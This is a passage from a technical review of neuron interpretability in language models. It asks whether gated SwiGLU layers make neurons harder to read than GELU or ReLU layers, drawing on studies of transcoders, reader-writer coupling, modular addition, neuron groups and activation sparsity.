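Studies that remove neurons mostly use random neurons as the control. Tang and colleagues switched off random neurons in Llama-2 and found that the model could still handle French, which showed that their French neurons were an unusual selection. This test couldn't show that neurons are better units than rotated axes, because the random neurons lie on the same axes as the chosen ones.

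Random directions and a full rotation give nearly the same result for a score that applies to one axis at a time, such as how well a description predicts the axis's activation. They differ for totals, such as how many axes a model needs on each token. Counting those requires a complete set of axes that reproduces the layer's output, so a handful of random directions isn't enough.

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction doesn't account for this. If steering with a neuron's output vector works better than steering with a random vector, this may be because the residual stream already varies a lot along the neuron's vector. The difference between two real activation vectors would be a stronger baseline.

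In Llama-3.1-8B, the down projection maps the MLP's hidden vector, which has 14,336 coordinates, to an output with 4,096. This discards information as well as mixing the neurons, so the output is not a rotated version of the hidden vector, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. The difference in circuit size that Arora and colleagues found between the hidden vector and the output therefore doesn't measure only the effect of changing the axes.

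A weight-shuffling control can either scramble the numbers within each vector or keep the vectors intact and pair one neuron's input vector with another's output vector. Both can show that the alignment between a neuron's input and output weights isn't due to chance, but neither shows what the neuron responds to. Some experiments, such as the clustering test that inneratom-ai ran on mixture-of-experts models, need their own controls.

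### When the axes are special but another basis is better

Neurons can score higher on average than randomly rotated axes even when most neurons are unexplained. Suppose one neuron in ten has a description that scores 0.8, while the other nine and every rotated axis score 0.05. The neurons' average is 0.125, two and a half times the rotated average, and with enough neurons the difference would be highly significant, but 90% of the neurons would still be unexplained. The comparison also can't rule out that some learned set of directions is better than both the neurons and the rotated axes.

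Transcoders are learned, sparse replacements for an MLP layer. They are trained to predict the layer's output from its input, without access to the hidden vector. Rotating the hidden vector leaves the input and output unchanged, so the training data don't identify which axes are the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features still align with individual neurons.

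To compare the two, they needed a single input direction for each pole of a gated neuron. At strong activations with an open gate, Swish(*g*) is close to *g*, so the activation is roughly the product of the gate value *g* and the up value *u*:

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

The positive pole therefore responds to the sum of the up and gate vectors, and the negative pole to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, a level that random directions almost never reach.

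Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers but were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, the pair shared 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. At a million features each, the pair shared 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, but slightly under half of the shared features matched a neuron by this definition.

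This is good evidence that neuron axes in late layers of gated models are more than a convenient basis for the hidden vector, although it isn't a rotation test. It also weakens the case for some learned features, because those that didn't match a neuron often stayed close to their random starting weights and contributed little to reproducing the real layer's response to small input changes.

Neurons did not outperform transcoder features on an automated test of how distinctive a unit's activations are. The two scored about the same when the test used only the strongest activations, but neurons' scores fell noticeably more than transcoder features' scores when the test sampled from the whole range.

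Neurons were most clearly worse than transcoder features on two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 phrases. The neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the passage that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons had been responding to something that occurred alongside the phrase in the test data. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the strongest-activating passage contained the phrase for 20.1% of the neurons.

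In a smaller example of the same kind, three neurons in layer 22 are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons isolate "red" more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. They treat the example as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that recombining them can help.

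## Comparing gated models with ReLU and GELU models

The Gemma neurons that respond to "red" also respond to unrelated things, but so do many neurons in GPT-2, so gating may not be the reason. To find out what the gate contributes, researchers need to know what the same model's neurons would be like without it. Setting Llama beside GPT-2 can't tell them, because the two models differ in nearly everything else as well:

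| | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 8 billion |
| Training text | About 40 gigabytes of web pages | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Layers | 48 | 32 |
| Neurons per layer | 6,400 | 14,336 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler version |
| Token input and output matrices | Shared | Separate |
| MLP layers | GELU | SwiGLU |

Any of these differences could make neurons easier or harder to read. For instance, Voita and colleagues think that moving LayerNorm was enough to change how specialised OPT-350M's neurons are. The description scores for GPT-2 XL and Llama are also hard to compare because they come from different tools.

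### Fewer neurons, more to describe

Even a perfectly matched pair of models would differ in the number of neurons, because of the gated layer's third weight matrix. If *d* is the width of the residual stream, and *h* and *h*′ are the numbers of neurons without and with a gate, equal parameters require

$$2dh = 3dh' \quad\Rightarrow\quad h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h$$

For *d* = 4,096 and the usual *h* = 4*d*, a layer has 16,384 neurons without a gate and about 10,900 with one at equal size. Each gated neuron has two input vectors, so the gated layer has about 21,800 input vectors, a third more than the ungated layer. Gating also raises the number of strong poles to describe by up to a third, because a gated neuron can have two and an ungated neuron has one.

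Suppose a gated layer and an ungated layer each have to represent 50,000 concepts, divided evenly among their neurons. Because the gated layer has fewer neurons, each one gets about 4.6 concepts, compared with 3.1 in the ungated layer. But each gated neuron has two poles, and each pole gets only 2.3 concepts. A researcher who writes one description per neuron would therefore find the gated layer harder to read, while one who describes the poles separately might find it easier.

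### What a fair test would need

A convincing experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Train pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with several random seeds, changing only the MLP layers.
2. Match the number of parameters in some pairs and the number of neurons in others, since no pair can match both.
3. Add a version with ReLU on the gate, to separate the effect of multiplying from the effect of Swish's negative values.
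4. Pick neurons at random, describe both poles with the same explainer and the same budget, and score the descriptions over the whole range of activations.
5. Do the same for randomly rotated axes in every model.

A neuron's readability score should weight each pole in proportion to its effect on the model. A GELU neuron's negative pole contributes so little that counting both poles equally would lower the neuron's score because of noise.

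The rotated axes matter because the two architectures may have different baselines. Suppose descriptions score 0.40 for neurons and 0.15 for rotated axes in the gated model, but 0.35 and 0.05 in the GELU model. The gated neurons would be slightly easier to describe, but neurons would outscore rotated axes by more in the GELU model (0.30, compared with 0.25 in the gated model).

This comparison would not be expensive. A pair of 124-million-parameter models has about 61,000 neurons, and describing them all would cost around $2,800 at the price Choi and colleagues paid for Llama. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022, when they trained matched models to test SoLU and had people rate the neurons. The closest experiments on gating have each done only part of this comparison.

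### Reader-writer coupling

Oh and colleagues trained a SwiGLU model with 123.5 million parameters and a GELU model with 123.6 million. Both have 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each gated layer has 2,046 neurons, and each ungated layer has 3,072. They trained each design with three seeds, using 2.47 billion tokens of educational web text per run. These are the most closely matched gated and ungated language models available, although they also differ in using Swish instead of GELU, which is a smaller change than adding the gate.

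Their question was whether training ties what a neuron reads to what it writes. They gave each neuron a pairing coordinate:

$$m = \bar{r} \cdot w_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the residual stream, averaged over a sample of tokens. If *m* is negative, adding a small multiple of the neuron's output vector to the stream would, on average, lower the neuron's activation. Oh and colleagues call such a neuron "opposed".

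To check that the link isn't an accident of the particular vectors in a layer, they used a re-pairing test:

1. Compute the Jacobian *J* from the layer's input to its output. Every neuron adds one term to it, built from its gradient and its output vector.
2. Measure how symmetric *J* is:

$$C(J) = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij} J_{ji}}{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2}$$

This is 1 if *J* is symmetric, −1 if it is antisymmetric, and 0 if its symmetric and antisymmetric parts are equally large.

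3. Shuffle the output vectors among the layer's neurons 999 times, leaving the gradients in place, and compute the score each time.
4. Compare the trained model's score with the shuffled ones.

If three neurons each read a different axis and write in the negative direction along it, *J* is minus the identity matrix and the score is 1. Giving each neuron the next one's output vector keeps the same set of vectors but lowers the score to 0.

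The trained GELU models beat all 999 shuffles with every seed, while untrained models fell within the shuffled range. In a larger GELU model with 405 million parameters, training raised the opposed share from half to 83.2%. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share was 98.5%. Oh and colleagues also shuffled a small model's output vectors partway through training and then resumed it. The output vectors turned back towards those their neurons would have had without the shuffle, while the input vectors hardly moved. The loss recovered well before the vectors did, so a different pairing of input and output vectors can work about equally well.

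The SwiGLU models also scored higher than every shuffle, but the gap between the trained score and the shuffled average was about a third as large as in the matched GELU models. So on this measure, training links what a neuron reads to what it writes less strongly when there is a gate. Restricting the shuffles to neurons with similar activity and output lengths left 99% of the gap in both designs.

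The gate also makes the sign harder to get from the weights. For a gated neuron with gate value *g* and up value *u*, leaving out the normalisation, the gradient is

$$r = \text{Swish}(g)\, w_{\text{up}} + u\,\text{Swish}'(g)\, w_{\text{gate}}$$

The first term changes sign when the gate closes, so a neuron that looks strengthening from its weights can come out as opposed if its gate is closed on most tokens. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, only about one neuron in 200 has an output vector that points away from its up vector, but all except about one in 200 are opposed by the pairing coordinate. In the ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained at the two larger sizes, weights and gradients gave the same sign for 96–99% of neurons. (The older GPT-2 Small is less tidy. In its first layer, the two ways of counting opposed neurons differ by 35 percentage points.)

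This disagreement grows during training. In the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers, the share of neurons where the two signs agree fell from 80% to 17%, while the share with a gate closed on average rose from 18% to 84%. Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small SwiGLU models. When they left out contributions from tokens with negative gate values, agreement returned to 90–92% in every gated model they tested. Agreement was 97.2% in a control with ReLU on the gate, so most of the disagreement comes from the negative values of Swish, not from the multiplication.

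All of these results concern weight geometry and gradients, and a neuron can be opposed even if no one can say what it detects. For example, in one control, Oh and colleagues trained small GELU and SwiGLU models on text with all its tokens in random order, so the models could learn only how common each token is. Both designs still passed the re-pairing test.

Oh and colleagues came closer to measuring readability in a census of their 405-million-parameter GELU models, in which language models sorted all 294,912 neurons from three seeds into fixed classes. Only about 8% of neurons clearly changed the next-token scores where they fired. About 71% worked mainly through later layers, and the largest class, with 29% of all neurons, was labeled "opaque-trigger". A second annotator chose the same class 76% of the time. They did not run the census on their SwiGLU models, and doing so would be the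 easiest way to use this work to compare what neurons mean in GELU and SwiGLU models.

### A task with a known answer

In a small enough task, researchers can check neurons against a solution they already understand. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Earlier work had shown that ungated networks solve this task using neurons whose activations rise and fall as the sum increases, often mostly at one frequency.

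Smithline and Mascioli measured each neuron's Fourier concentration, the share of its variation that belongs to its strongest frequency. A neuron that follows a single wave scores 1. They matched the parameters of the gated and ungated models to within about 1%, used five seeds, and got nearly perfect accuracy from both:

| | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 512 | 340 |
| Average concentration, single neurons | 0.34 | 0.17 |
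| Concentration along the first principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Variance covered by ten principal components | 85.8% | 100.0% |

The principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. So the gated model has clean waves, but along combinations of neurons. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that gating rotates the structure out of the neuron basis.

In one seed they also measured the two readings separately. The concentration was 0.36 for the gate values and 0.37 for the up values, compared with 0.44 for ungated neurons, but only 0.22 for their product. Trigonometry suggests why. For two waves with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$,

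$$\cos(f_1 s)\cos(f_2 s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big((f_1+f_2)s\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big((f_1-f_2)s\big)$$

so multiplying two pure waves of different frequencies gives an equal mixture of two new ones, and the concentration halves. If both readings have the same frequency, the product is a single wave plus a constant and stays clean. This is the same condition as for double checking, where both readings test for one concept. It also means that part of the loss is a matter of description. "Frequency 5 times frequency 7" is a perfectly good account of a neuron, but it scores badly on a measure that looks for one wave.

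The evidence is limited. The difference of 0.17 is only about two standard errors because results varied so much between seeds, and the ungated layers have bias terms that the gated ones lack. A second task, adding 7 to a three-digit number, gave a sharper contrast. With 128 neurons each, the ungated model's average concentration was 0.45 and the gated model's was 0.07, so neuron count can't explain that difference. Both tasks are far from language, though. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found many arithmetic neurons with simple rules, much as they did in Pythia and GPT-J.

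### The same method on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Another approach is to take released models and at least keep the method the same. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of neurons that fire together in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They put a layer's activations in a table *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

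$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

In semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, each column of *Z* is a group of neurons with positive or negative weights, and *Y* holds the nonnegative strength of each group on each token. The method suits gated neurons because a neuron can have a positive weight in one group and a negative weight in another, which keeps its two poles apart without special treatment.

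To test each group, GPT-4o-mini described it from the text where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The score is the logarithm of how much more closely the activations resembled the group on the fitting sentences than on the others. Over 75% of groups had a positive score across the layers of Llama and Gemma, and GPT-2 showed similar trends. Llama and GPT-2 had comparatively high scores in the first layer.

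Groups for related concepts also overlap in both kinds of model. In GPT-2, the days of the week share a core of neurons. Amplifying that core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score and lowered nearly all the others. In Llama, broad groups promoted 46% of the tokens that their narrower subgroups promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

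These similarities are about groups of neurons, and Shafran and colleagues did not score single neurons for comparison. They also chose the group sizes, keeping the top 1% of neurons in Llama and Gemma and 5% in GPT-2, which is about 150 neurons per group in both Llama and GPT-2 Small. A difference in average scores would not have meant much either, because it would depend on which layers one compared. Within Llama alone, the average ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last.

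Other methods that work on both kinds of model give similar results. For example, Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons in OPT, BLOOM and Llama-2. The strongest recent result for neurons comes only from gated models. Arora and colleagues found their small circuits for verb agreement in Llama and Gemma 2, and without the same benchmark on GPT-2 or Pythia, it is unclear whether the gate helped.

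### Sparse activity with and without a gate

If few neurons are active at a time, there is less to explain about each prediction. The simplest measure is the share of activations that are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports it for two ungated models with squared ReLU, which squares whatever ReLU lets through, and *Stochastic activations* (2025) for gated layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different activation functions:

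| Model | Activation function | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | Squared ReLU, no gate | 82% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | Squared ReLU, no gate | 92.7% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | ReLU on the gate | 94.8% |
| The same design | Swish on the gate | 0.0002% |
| The same design | Swish, then ReLU late in training | 79.9% |

Exact zeros evidently depend on the activation function and hardly at all on the multiplication. They also make the neurons look more selective than they are, because some of the ReLU model's zeros come from dead neurons, according to *Stochastic activations*.

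For models without exact zeros, researchers can remove small activations and see how much removal the model tolerates. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept just enough of the largest activations for their sizes to add up to a chosen share of the total. With activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a share of 80%, they would keep the 5 and the 3 and remove half of the entries. They found the largest fraction they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy on nine sets of questions. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, this fraction was generally higher for larger models. They could also remove more entries from the product of the gate and up values than from either factor alone.

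That last result is expected if the product is large only when two conditions hold together, but an untrained network would show it too. If the gate and up values are independent draws from a normal distribution, applying ReLU to one of them gives a kurtosis of about 5.4, and multiplying the result by the other raises it to 18. A gated neuron with random weights therefore looks more selective than an ungated one, so any comparison of sparsity between the designs should subtract the sparsity of untrained models. Szatkowski and colleagues tested only gated models, but their rule would work equally well on GPT-2.

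Engineers have also converted gated models, including Llama, to ReLU to save computation. Szatkowski and colleagues warn that this often takes extra training and can lower quality, and the converted model in *Stochastic activations* was not competitive. A converted model and its original would still make an unusually close pair for interpretability research, since they share the same depth, width and pretraining. Comparing descriptions of their neurons would show how much the negative values of Swish affect readability, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the multiplication, which both models keep.

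### Narrower detectors or more to explain

Multiplying two readings of the input may make a SwiGLU neuron fire for narrower reasons than a ReLU or GELU neuron. This follows from the geometry when both readings test for the same concept, and Gerstner and Schütze found clear examples of it in OLMo-7B. No controlled comparison supports it yet. The sparsity of the product is weak evidence because random weights also produce some of it. The small circuits found in Llama are weak evidence too, since no one has run the same test on ungated models.

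The more pessimistic view is that there is more to explain about a gated neuron. In the worst case, according to Gerstner and Schütze, its three weight vectors combine "three completely different meaning components". The controlled experiments tend to support this view. The most direct evidence comes from Smithline and Mascioli, who found that gating made single neurons less clean on two small tasks. Oh and colleagues found a looser link between what a neuron reads and what it writes in an actual language model, but that mainly limits what an analyst can infer about a gated neuron without running the model.

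The evidence that gating makes neurons harder to read is therefore moderate for toy tasks and weak for language models. Gating seems unlikely to make the clearest neurons much more or less readable, because researchers keep finding the same kinds of neurons in gated and ungated models. It could still have a substantial effect on a typical neuron, and that effect may depend on whether the gate and up values are described separately or only as a product. In the addition task, each value was nearly as clean as an ungated neuron, so describing them separately would have shown a much smaller loss of readability than describing only their product.
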